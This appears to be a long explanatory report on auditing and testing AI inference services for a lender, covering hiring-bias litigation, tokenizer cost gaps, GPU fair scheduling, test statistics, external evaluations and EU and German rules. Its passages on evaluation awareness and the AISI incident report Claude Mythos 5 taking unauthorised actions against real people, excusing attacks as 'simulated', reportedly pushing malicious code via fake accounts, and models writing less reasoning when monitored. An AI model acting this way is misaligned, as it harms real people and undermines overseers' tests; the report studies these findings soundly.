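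In September 2026 the applicants asked the court to let them sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked the judge to break up the group of older applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says it is a software vendor and made none of the decisions, since its customers switch on and configure the features and their own staff decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people, and that the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the available data did not include it. The applicants argue that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing staff, which could reproduce past bias. Workday disputes this. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the tools discriminate.

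Some of the evidence on each side is weaker than it looks. Workday points out that applicants report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. But people who join such a lawsuit have mostly failed to get jobs, so they would report rejections from both kinds of employer even if the features were biased. Mobley's 100 rejections are not conclusive either. Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives the applicants' figures for 2024 as more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million offers, or about one offer per 13 applications. If each application independently had that chance of success, about one person in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row by luck. Such runs of rejections would be more common in reality, because people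 who get a job usually stop applying. Comparing older and younger applicants with similar qualifications, with and without the AI features, would be much more informative.

The lender's arrangement falls somewhere between the spreadsheet and Workday, because the lender writes the criteria but the model judges who meets them. The company that hosts the model may not have built it. None of the rulings covers such a company, and employment law doesn't govern loans. Strydom advises employers to record which AI features they turned on, what criteria they set and why, and to gather their own evidence that their screening is fair. The lender could do the same by keeping each version of its instruction, along with the model, the endpoint and the decisions.

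### Why some languages cost more

Providers usually charge by the token, and the same text can need several times as many tokens in one language as in another. The difference arises when a developer builds the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A common method, byte-pair encoding, works as follows:

1. It starts with bytes, the small units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte and a Burmese character three.
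2. It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large sample of text and merges it into a new unit.
3. It repeats this until it has a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 or 200,000 tokens.

If most of the sample is in English, a word such as "loan" soon becomes a single token, while a Burmese word may stay in many small pieces. One can measure the difference as a premium:

premium = tokens for a text in the language / tokens for the same text in English

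Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues (2023) compared how many tokens 17 tokenizers needed for the same sentences, which translators had put into about 200 languages. The same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Even Portuguese and German needed about 50% more tokens than English with the tokenizer that GPT-4 used at the time. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) reports that the unfair costs found earlier between English and Japanese extend to 21 more languages.

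Newer tokenizers have reduced some of the largest premiums. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, it published token counts for a short greeting in 20 languages. In Gujarati, an Indian language with its own script, the greeting took 145 tokens with the old tokenizer and 33 with the new one. The English count went from 27 to 24, so the Gujarati premium fell from about 5.4 to 1.4. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models use an extended version of the same tokenizer. These figures may not hold for other texts or rarer languages, because OpenAI tested only one greeting and chose which languages to show.

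To see what a premium costs, take the loan application of 1,000 tokens and GLM-5.3's price of $1.40 per million input tokens:

| Premium | Tokens | Price | KV cache at 150 kilobytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (English) | 1,000 | 0.14 cents | 150 megabytes |
| 1.4 | 1,400 | 0.20 cents | 210 megabytes |
| 5.4 | 5,400 | 0.76 cents | 810 megabytes |

The price hardly matters for one application, but it does for a service that handles millions of messages. A high premium also means less text fits in the context window and answers take longer.

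The premium depends on what the text contains. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) examines explanations of programming errors, which mix ordinary prose with code and English error names. This mix lowers the overall premium. If half of the tokens in the English version are code and the prose needs three times as many tokens in another language, the whole text needs only twice as many. A loan application full of figures might also have a lower premium. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) measures premiums for French and regional languages in tokenizers from 2026, so the issue is not confined to languages with unusual scripts.

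Developers can measure and reduce differences in cost between languages. *TokEval* (2026) tests tokenizers on 31 languages in 11 scripts. Its measures include a Gini coefficient, a statistic that economists use for income inequality, which is zero if every language costs the same. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) chooses each merge to help the language that the tokenizer currently handles worst. An inference provider can't easily change a model's tokenizer, because the model learns the tokenizer's vocabulary during training. The provider could charge the same for the same content in every language, but the GPU would still have to process the extra tokens, so the provider or its other customers would bear the cost.

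Equal prices would not guarantee equal quality. *TokEval* measures only the cost of splitting text, not how well a model works in each language. To compare quality, a tester has to ask the same questions in every language. MMLU-ProX, a 2025 benchmark, uses the same exam questions in 29 languages and found gaps of up to 24.3% between widely used languages and those with little training text, though the models tested are no longer current. A lender with applicants in two languages can run a similar test by translating old applications and checking whether the decisions change.

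### Fair shares of a busy GPU

The lender also competes with other customers for computing time. By default, the serving engine vLLM takes requests in the order they arrive. If another customer sends 10,000 requests at once, a loan application that arrives a second later waits behind all of them. Rate limits would shorten the queue, but they can leave GPUs idle while a customer who has reached the limit still has requests to run. They also count a 50-token request the same as a 50,000-token one.

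Ying Sheng and colleagues propose a different method, the Virtual Token Counter, in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024). The engine keeps a counter for each customer and works in four steps:

1. When memory becomes free, the engine takes the next request from the customer with the lowest counter among those waiting.
2. It adds the tokens of that request's prompt to the customer's counter.
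3. It raises the counter again with every token the model writes. This matters because nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be.
4. When a customer returns after a quiet period, the engine lifts their counter to at least the lowest level among the customers already waiting.

The last step prevents customers from saving up unused time. Suppose the lender stops at night with its counter at 50,000, and by morning the only other customer has reached 900,000. The lift raises the lender's counter to 900,000, so the two share the machine when the lender returns. Without it, the lender would have priority until it had used 850,000 tokens, and the other customer would get almost nothing until then.

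Sheng and colleagues prove a limit on how unequal the shares can become. Let W be the service that a customer has received, with each prompt token counting w_p and each output token w_q. For two customers f and g who both have requests waiting throughout a period,

|W_f − W_g| ≤ 2 · max(w_p · L, w_q · M)

Here L is the longest permitted prompt and M is the number of tokens that fit in the engine's memory at once. If L is 10,000, M is 100,000, and the weights are 1 and 2, the difference cannot exceed 400,000 units. This limit stays the same over time, whereas the difference can keep growing if the engine serves requests in order of arrival. A customer who is alone on the machine can use all of it, so no capacity is wasted.

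An equal share can still be too small. If 100 customers are waiting, each gets about a hundredth of the machine, however urgent their work. The method also divides capacity between accounts, so a customer who opens ten accounts could get ten shares. And because it measures service in tokens, a lender whose applications need 5.4 times as many tokens as they would in English could process fewer than a fifth as many as an English-language lender with the same share of the machine. Sheng and colleagues allow for other measures of service, but using a different one here would make other customers wait while the engine processed the extra tokens.

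## Testing before release and during operation

The lender can time its own requests but can't see how long other customers wait, so only the provider can check that everyone gets a fair share of the GPUs. With other requirements too, the person who needs the result often can't run the test. For each requirement, the table gives one test that can be run before release and one that works only on the live service. "Release" means the day a provider opens a new version to customers, or the day the lender starts using it for real decisions.

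| Requirement | Before release | Only in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Fill the cache with marked text, send over-long and cancelled requests, and read the answers (provider) | Time prompts that another account has just sent (customer, auditor) |
| Confidentiality of prompts | Inspect the serving software and its log settings (provider, auditor) | Plant credentials that raise an alarm when someone uses them (customer, auditor) |
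| Secrecy of the model | Try to extract weights through the planned output options (provider, auditor) | Look for many accounts sending variations of one prompt (provider) |
| Privacy of training data | Attempt membership inference on records randomly included in or left out of training (provider, auditor) | Search answers for passages copied from the training data (provider) |
| Integrity of the model | Check the fingerprint of the installed weights (provider, auditor) | Compare answers with those of a trusted copy (customer, auditor) |
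| Availability | Switch off machines and see whether others take over (provider) | Send a short request every minute (customer, auditor) |
| Robustness to ordinary variation | Misspell and reformat old applications (customer, auditor) | Compare decisions with later repayments (customer) |
| Robustness to attack | Let an attacker adapt within a stated budget (provider, customer, auditor) | Investigate suspicious live applications (customer) |
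| Fairness between groups | Compare error rates on old applications (customer, auditor) | Compare error rates among new applicants (customer) |
| Fairness between languages | Ask the same questions in each language (provider, customer, auditor) | Compare bills and complaints by language (provider, customer) |
| Fairness between customers | Simulate a flood of requests from one account (provider) | Compare waiting times across accounts (provider) |

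### What a clean result proves

Suppose the lender misspells a word in each of 1,000 old applications and the model's decision never changes. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If each test fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

With 95% confidence, the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. For a lender with 10,000 applications a month, that still allows up to 30 changed decisions a month. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the lender would need 30,000 tests without a failure.

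The tests also have to be independent. If the 1,000 applications are 50 applications with 20 similar misspellings each, and the model treats all 20 alike, n is closer to 50 and the limit rises to about 6%. A developer who repairs a failure needs a fresh set of tests to use the formula again, because the repair was aimed at the old ones.

Comparing two groups takes more cases. To tell an error rate p₁ from another, p₂, a tester needs about

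n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people in each group. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it detects a real difference four times out of five. For error rates of 10% and 5%, n is 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430. If the error in question is a wrong flag, all 430 must be people who would have repaid. For rates of 10% and 7.5%, the number rises to about 2,000.

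An audit with 100 people per group would miss the difference between 10% and 5% almost three-quarters of the time. A report of "no significant difference" therefore means little unless it gives the group sizes.

A test of a model's abilities can also be too easy. In June 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, and concluded that it would need more hard tasks.

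### Faults at a limit

Random sampling is a poor way to find a fault that occurs only at a limit. Suppose one request in 100,000 is too long for some part of the memory and every such request fails. A random sample of 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of including one, and the tester would need about 300,000 requests for a 95% chance. The 3/n rule still holds, since one failure in 100,000 is far below 3 in 1,000, but even one in 100,000 is unacceptable if each failure reveals another customer's data.

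A tester who knows the limit needs only four requests: one just below it, one exactly at it, one just above it and one at the advertised maximum. Running these requests and reading the answers would have exposed the GLM-5.3 leak at Cloudflare. Other limits to test include a full batch, an empty form and a request that the customer cancels at the last moment. Some problems may appear only when several limits are reached together. A provider can test all 1,024 combinations of ten settings with two extremes each, but 30 such settings have more than a billion combinations. Customers know the advertised context window but few of the other limits, so the provider has to do most of this testing.

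### From offline tests to full release

*Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production* (Bayram and Ahmed, 2022) describes a cycle in which developers test a model on unseen data, deploy it without disrupting existing services, monitor it for declining performance and retrain it. A careful provider releases the model in stages, each of which exposes more people to any remaining fault.

Testing starts with offline tests, which run stored inputs with known answers. The provider can repeat these tests after every change to catch wrong decisions, format changes and accuracy losses from quantization. They miss faults that depend on other customers or on requests that are not in the stored set.

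In red teaming, people or programs try to make the system fail. This finds weaknesses that ordinary requests don't reveal and measures how much effort they take to exploit. A universal jailbreak, for example, is a general way around a model's safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time the institute's testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, but that every system they tested was still vulnerable.

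With shadow traffic, the provider copies real requests to the new version but sends customers only the old version's answers. This catches crashes, delays and changed decisions on prompts that testers would not have written. The lender can do the same by sending each application to both models and acting only on the old model's answer. At GLM-5.3's price, sending 10,000 applications to the second model costs about $14 a month in input tokens. If the models disagree on 200 of them, a loan officer can read those 200. Shadow traffic can't show how people react to the new answers, and an agent that makes payments needs simulated accounts to avoid paying twice.

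Next, the provider releases the new version to a small share of users, say 1%. If the service handles a million requests a day, 10,000 go to the new version. A rise in the error rate from 0.5% to 1% would cause about 100 errors a day instead of 50, which is too many to be chance. A fault that affects one request in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing that day. Faults that depend on heavy load may not appear until all users have moved to the new version. The provider should choose the users at random, because volunteers tend to be more skilled and more forgiving.

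Rollback, or switching back to the old version, limits how long a fault causes harm but doesn't detect the fault. It works only if the provider has kept the old weights, settings and software together. It can't undo a leak of text, and a lender can reconsider wrongly rejected applicants only if it has recorded which version was used for each application.

### Monitoring without the right answers

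Once a model is in use, nobody knows straight away which of its decisions are right. The lender can begin by checking whether the applications still resemble those in its tests. Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, list statistics for comparing data held on different devices, and the same statistics work for different months. One is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. For ordered categories, it is

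D = Σ |F(i) − G(i)|

where F(i) and G(i) are the shares of applications in category i or below, in the old and new data.

Suppose 30% of applicants in the test data had low incomes, 50% had middle incomes and 20% had high incomes, and this month's shares are 45%, 40% and 15%. The distance is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, because turning the test shares into this month's would mean moving 15% of applicants from the middle band to the low one and 5% from the high band to the middle. Whether 0.20 is large depends on how far apart ordinary months have been.

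Such a statistic compares only the inputs the lender chose to measure. Dang and colleagues distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. A recession can change the outcomes without changing what applicants put on their forms, in which case the distance stays at zero. A large distance may also be harmless if the model handles the new applicants well.

The lender can also monitor the share of applications that the model flags. If the share rises from 15% to 20%, either the applicants or the service may have changed. To help find out which, the lender sends the model the same few hundred old applications every day as reference prompts, including many borderline ones, whose results are most likely to change if the service changes slightly. If the model flags more of these too, the service has changed, and the lender can use a substitution audit to look for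 the cause. If the results stay the same, the applicants have probably changed.

Repayment records eventually show whether a prediction was correct, but they arrive months or years late and cover only people who got a loan, so they never reveal wrongful rejections. Loans that an officer approves despite a flag don't represent all flagged applicants, because the officer picks the safest-looking cases. The lender could instead approve a random 2% of applicants flagged as likely to default. With 1,500 flags a month, that makes 360 loans a year, enough to estimate the share of correct flags to within about five percentage points. If 60% of flags are correct, about 216 of those loans will default, so a lender might limit the experiment to small loans.

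User reports can reveal faults that no statistic was designed to find, but only if the people affected can detect them. The customers whose text leaked at Cloudflare received normal answers, and a rejected applicant probably doesn't know that a model was involved. Bug bounties attract outsiders who try unusual requests. Gadi Evron of Knostic reported the GLM-5.3 leak through Cloudflare's programme. However, a month without bounty reports can't be used in the 3/n formula, because nobody knows how many tests people ran.

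### When nobody records the group

Monitoring fairness requires knowing each applicant's group, the model's decision and the eventual outcome. The inference provider usually knows only the decision. The lender knows the district but may not know an applicant's race, and US law generally stops lenders from asking about race except on mortgage applications.

Some lenders and auditors guess each person's group from their surname and address. Wrong guesses can make a real gap between groups look smaller. Suppose two groups of equal size have error rates of 10% and 5%, and the guess is right 80% of the time for both. The people labeled as the first group will show an error rate of 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 5% = 9%, and those labeled as the second will show 6%. The measured gap is three points instead of five, and detecting it takes about 1,200 people per group instead of 430. The measured gap can also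 be too large if the model's output depends on surnames, because people whose names make their group easy to guess may then get the worst results.

A lender can ask applicants to volunteer which group they belong to instead of guessing, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. Small groups remain hard to monitor even with perfect records. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, the lender needs 21,500 applications to find 430 members of the group, and more if it is counting only members who would repay.

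### Tests with other settings

A test result applies to the whole configuration, which includes the weights, their precision, the system prompt, the filters, the tools and the amount of reasoning. Changing any of these can change the result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent without the additional safeguards used in production. Such tests help a developer measure the model itself but probably overstate how often an attack succeeds against the full service. They also can't show how often the filters block harmless requests. If a filter blocked 0.5% of 10,000 loan applications a month, 50 would get no answer, and badly written software might treat them as flagged.

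Other tests give the model more freedom than most customers would. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic uses on its generally available models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. The result is strong evidence about what the model will do in that setting, but 9 in 43 is not the rate to expect from a service with filters and no internet access.

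The weights can differ too. METR's published observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 are based on an early snapshot and date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before publication. The lender can avoid most of this uncertainty by testing through the endpoint it will use for real decisions, with the same instruction and settings.

### Models that recognise tests

A test is also less informative if the model notices it and behaves differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as a system's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, and evaluation invariance as the extent to which it behaves the same either way. Test results remain useful if a model is aware but still invariant.

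On 2 December 2026, the UK institute AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, based on its tests of models before release. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

Given this finding, testers can't assume that a model takes their scenarios for ordinary use. The finding doesn't show that the model concluded each time that it was being tested, or that it behaved better as a result. The figure also doesn't apply to all tests, let alone to customers' requests. If the model raised the same question just as often in real work, the question alone would not help it distinguish tests from real work.

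Suppose that such a test is run 1,000 times without a failure, but that in 960 of those runs the model considered whether it was being tested. A sceptic who discounts those runs is left with 40, and under the 3/n rule the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 7.5%. That is a worst case, because it assumes that the 960 runs provide no evidence of how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

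Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested or monitored. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them that a monitor was watching. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal state to score transcripts from its own behavioural audits. The readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a model might also behave worse in a test if it believes that nothing in it is real.

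XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because their training had improved or because they were aware of being tested. Testers could help settle this by running the same tasks with and without clues that the tasks are artificial and comparing the rates of bad behaviour. To distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 5%, they would again need about 430 runs of each kind.

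The possibility that a model believes it is in a simulation undermines good test results more than bad ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that, in simulated versions of the AISI incident, Mythos 5 often justified attacking people by claiming, on invalid grounds, that they were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

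The lender's own tests offer fewer clues because old applications look much like new ones. Shadow traffic offers even fewer because the requests are real.

### What outside testers may see before release

Outside testers have mostly worked through the same kind of interface as customers. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that developers have typically let these testers query versions of a model before release, sometimes including versions without the usual refusals. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access with the model's reasoning visible, along with scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR was not paid, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

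A developer can also choose its testers. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that only US organisations tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, and that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the British institute. The public can see little of what governments check. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the US administration declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing programme.

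Even extensive testing of the finished model misses some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that some dangers arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and that many depend on the company's procedures. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore begun to let some evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was starting to get "employee-like" access and would publish its risk assessments.

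OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covers work with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how six people worked at OpenAI for four months. They had limited access to training, evaluations and internal use, and were allowed to explain publicly what limited their work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most exact terms. From early December, Transluce staff have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected evaluations and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results on internal-only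 models, but an OpenAI oversight committee will receive the full findings. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the program falls far short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. None of the assessors can read the company's internal chat, and Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

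The right to report refusals helps readers judge a clean result, because they can see what the testers were unable to check. But these arrangements concern the companies that develop the most advanced models, so a lender that rents an open model from a smaller inference provider can't rely on them to find a fault in that provider's cache, logs or settings.

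## What makes a service trustworthy: audits, certificates and legal duties

Since the lender can't inspect a small provider's cache or logs, it usually has to rely on documents such as an auditor's report, a certificate or a contract. These can lead customers to trust a service that doesn't deserve it, as some of OpenRouter's zero-data-retention labels did.

Trustworthiness is a property of a service and is distinct from customers' trust in it. A service is trustworthy with respect to a stated requirement if it meets that requirement and someone other than the provider can check the evidence. The German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS (2021) calls certification a proven way to build trust in AI, but whether a service deserves that trust depends on what the auditor checked.

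### Germany's catalogue for AI cloud services

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published the AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4) in February 2021 for services like the lender's. Its criteria cover seven areas: security and robustness, performance and functionality, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability, and bias. Use of the catalogue is voluntary. The BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* explains what several of the criteria require.

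**Attacks on the model (SR-02).** The provider must include attacks specific to AI, such as extracting data from a model, in its risk management. An auditor can check whether the risk assessment covers such attacks and ask for evidence that the chosen safeguards are running. If the provider says it limits queries to prevent extraction, the auditor can ask for the settings and records of blocked accounts.

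**Access to data (DM-02).** The provider must control who can access training and input data. An auditor can compare the list of people who have access with the list of people who need it, then check when access ended for a sample of former employees.

**Explanations (EX-01 and EX-02).** The provider must analyse how far its service needs to be explainable and act on the result. The audit report records this need, the measures taken and their limits. If a provider decided that its customers need no explanations, a lender that has to tell applicants why it rejected them would learn from the report that the service does not suit it.

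These criteria specify what the provider must analyse and document, but the customer has to judge whether the result is good enough. The provider reports how robust the service is and the limits of that robustness. The BSI considers it an open question how far anyone can audit robustness or explainability.

AIC4 builds on C5, the BSI's general catalogue for cloud security, without repeating it. C5 requires systematic risk management, and AIC4's criterion SR-02 extends this to attacks on AI. The BSI says a customer usually needs both reports. A leaked password like the one at Together AI falls under C5, however good the provider's AI controls are. The audit firm KPMG says an AIC4 audit requires a valid C5 attestation, although the BSI in principle allows AIC4 to be combined with a comparable catalogue.

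As with C5, there are two types of audit. A Type 1 report covers whether suitable controls were in place on a certain date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, so it is much more useful to the lender.

The BSI updated C5 in 2026. According to heise's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more*, the new version defines terms such as "location" and "partition" more exactly, and providers must disclose where customer data is and which countries' laws apply to them and their parent companies. The new version also has much more precise rules for containers, the packages in which cloud companies run software, and adds criteria for encryption that can withstand quantum computers. It divides criteria into sub-criteria, which makes audits easier to compare. These changes help a lender find out where its applications go, but they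 don't update the AI criteria.

### How well AIC4 fits language models

BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) covers services that use standard machine learning and improve with training data. It was written for methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, and deep neural networks. Language models are deep neural networks, and the BSI lists text processing as a typical use. But the catalogue does not explicitly focus on reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily to train language models.

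The broad criteria remain useful. Although the term "prompt injection" only appeared in 2022, an auditor can treat it as an AI-specific attack under SR-02. The criteria on training data are harder to apply when an inference provider rents out an open model that another company trained, since the provider may know little about that data. An auditor would also have to decide how to treat hidden system prompts, model substitution and a shared KV cache, which are central to the lender's service today.

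The BSI has decided not to update AIC4 while international work on test criteria continues. The catalogue covers bias only where it affects information security, because the BSI has no mandate to judge ethical questions. An AIC4 report is therefore not evidence that the lender's model treats two districts equally, even though "bias" is one of the seven areas. The report also does not establish that the provider handles personal data legally.

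A newer BSI catalogue, d-fine's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, suits the lender better. It describes almost 100 criteria in ten areas, including fairness, and lists suitable testing methods and possible tools for each. The project's researchers developed the criteria from real uses in the financial sector.

### Testing a product or a management process

Fraunhofer IAIS distinguishes the quality of an AI system from the quality of the organisation that runs it. A lender needs evidence of both, because a good model can deteriorate under careless management and even a well-managed company can sell a model that makes too many mistakes.

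ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for how organizations manage AI. A company that wants a certificate must set an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside certifier checks that this management system exists and works. The certificate does not show whether a particular model wrongly flags 5% or 15% of reliable borrowers.

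NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", an organisation tests its system for properties such as security and fairness, but it chooses its own measures and decides what results are acceptable. NIST does not certify anyone, so a provider that says it "follows the NIST framework" tells the lender little unless it also shows the measurements.

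The AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives auditors more specific instructions. In the parts on auditing and application security, *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) mostly has them examine policies and records, but some checks test the service itself. Auditors test whether customer interfaces enforce passwords and rate limits, and confirm that filters for hostile prompts are active. They also check how the provider warns customers about vulnerabilities, which was a weak point at Cloudflare after the GLM-5.3 leak.

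The lender also has duties under the matrix. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* has auditors confirm that a customer's purchasing policies and contracts include audit requirements for its vendors.

Other schemes focus on the product. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021) presents a catalogue for certifying machine-learning applications. The catalogue is available from the testing company TÜV Austria.

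| Framework | Mainly examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AIC4 | Process, with the provider's own measurements of the product | Audit report |
| AI Controls Matrix | Process, with some tests of the product | Findings for each control |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Process | Certificate |
| NIST framework | Process, with measurements the organisation chooses | None from NIST |
| TÜV Austria's catalogue | Product | Certificate |
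| BSI's finance catalogue | Both | Test results for each criterion |

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes some requirements compulsory for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess whether a person is creditworthy. The Act would therefore cover the lender's model if the lender operated in the EU.

Article 10 requires the data sets for training, validation and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The developer must examine them for biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. A separate article, added in 2026, covers permission to use sensitive personal data for this purpose.

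Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the developer measured it. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It must also resist attacks on confidentiality and attempts to change its behaviour, including poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

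Neither article sets a numerical threshold. Article 10 does not specify whether to require equal false positive rates or equal predictive value, and Article 15 does not define an appropriate error rate. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details, and a system that conforms to an officially published standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one such standard. It covers quality management, so it also deals with process.

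These duties fall mainly on what the Act calls the "provider", which is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. This may not be the inference provider. A lender that writes its own instruction for a general-purpose model and uses the result to judge applicants is probably the provider under the Act. If the lender bought a finished credit-scoring product instead, the seller would normally be the provider, and the lender would have the lighter duties of a user.

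A lender in the first position needs information that only the inference provider has. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the lender needs to comply. It also lets authorities impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of this duty.

The amendment also postponed the rules, because the standards and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, Articles 10 and 15 do not yet apply to anyone:

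| High-risk system | Articles 10 and 15 apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses such as credit and hiring | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A private system already in use on the relevant date is exempt, but the law firm Cooley notes that a significant change to its design triggers full compliance. Replacing the language model would probably count as such a change, and hosted models rarely stay available for long, so the lender shouldn't expect to keep the exemption for years.

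For credit scoring, the Act lets the legal provider assess its own compliance without an outside body. The provider must meet the requirements and document its compliance, and authorities can demand the documents, but the system that scores an applicant may not have been independently tested.

### Turning a requirement into a contract term

A contract can set the numerical requirements that the law leaves out. Truong and Nguyen's *QoA4ML* (2021) describes a format for writing these requirements into contracts for machine-learning services. Each term specifies an attribute (such as accuracy), a value, its unit, and whether the value is a minimum or maximum. Software compares the value with live measurements and reports any violation.

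One sample contract is for a service that monitors equipment at mobile-phone masts. It requires the model's predictions and the customer's input data each to be at least 80% accurate. If bad data causes bad predictions, the system can record only the data violation, so the provider isn't held responsible for the customer's mistake.

The limits must be chosen carefully. One of the paper's examples allows prediction performance to differ between groups by up to 15%. If that means percentage points, a model that wrongly flags 5% of reliable borrowers in one district and 15% in another would be acceptable. In an experiment, Truong and Nguyen set the maximum response time at the observed average, and between 8% and 41% of responses exceeded it, depending on the set-up. Responses will often take longer than average even when nothing is wrong, so contracts usually specify a time that 95% or 99%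 of responses must meet.

A reported violation does not compensate anybody, so the lender also needs a remedy. It could ask its inference provider for this clause, which guards against unannounced changes to the model:

> Each working day, the customer sends the endpoint 500 reference applications, chosen at random from 10,000 for which the customer has recorded the accepted version's decisions. If more than 10 decisions differ from the record on two consecutive working days, the provider must restore the accepted version within 24 hours, refund all fees since the last passed test, and pay $10 for each application from that period that the customer re-examines. After two breaches in six months, the customer may end the contract without charge. The provider is not liable for differences caused by the customer's own changes.

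The limit of 10 allows for randomness. If the accepted version changes 0.8% of its decisions between runs, or about four in 500, it has about a 0.3% chance of exceeding the limit on any one day. The chance that it does so on two given days in a row is less than one in 100,000. If a different model changed 4% of decisions, the test would catch it within two days about 98% of the time. At GLM-5.3's price, the test costs about 70 cents a day in input tokens.

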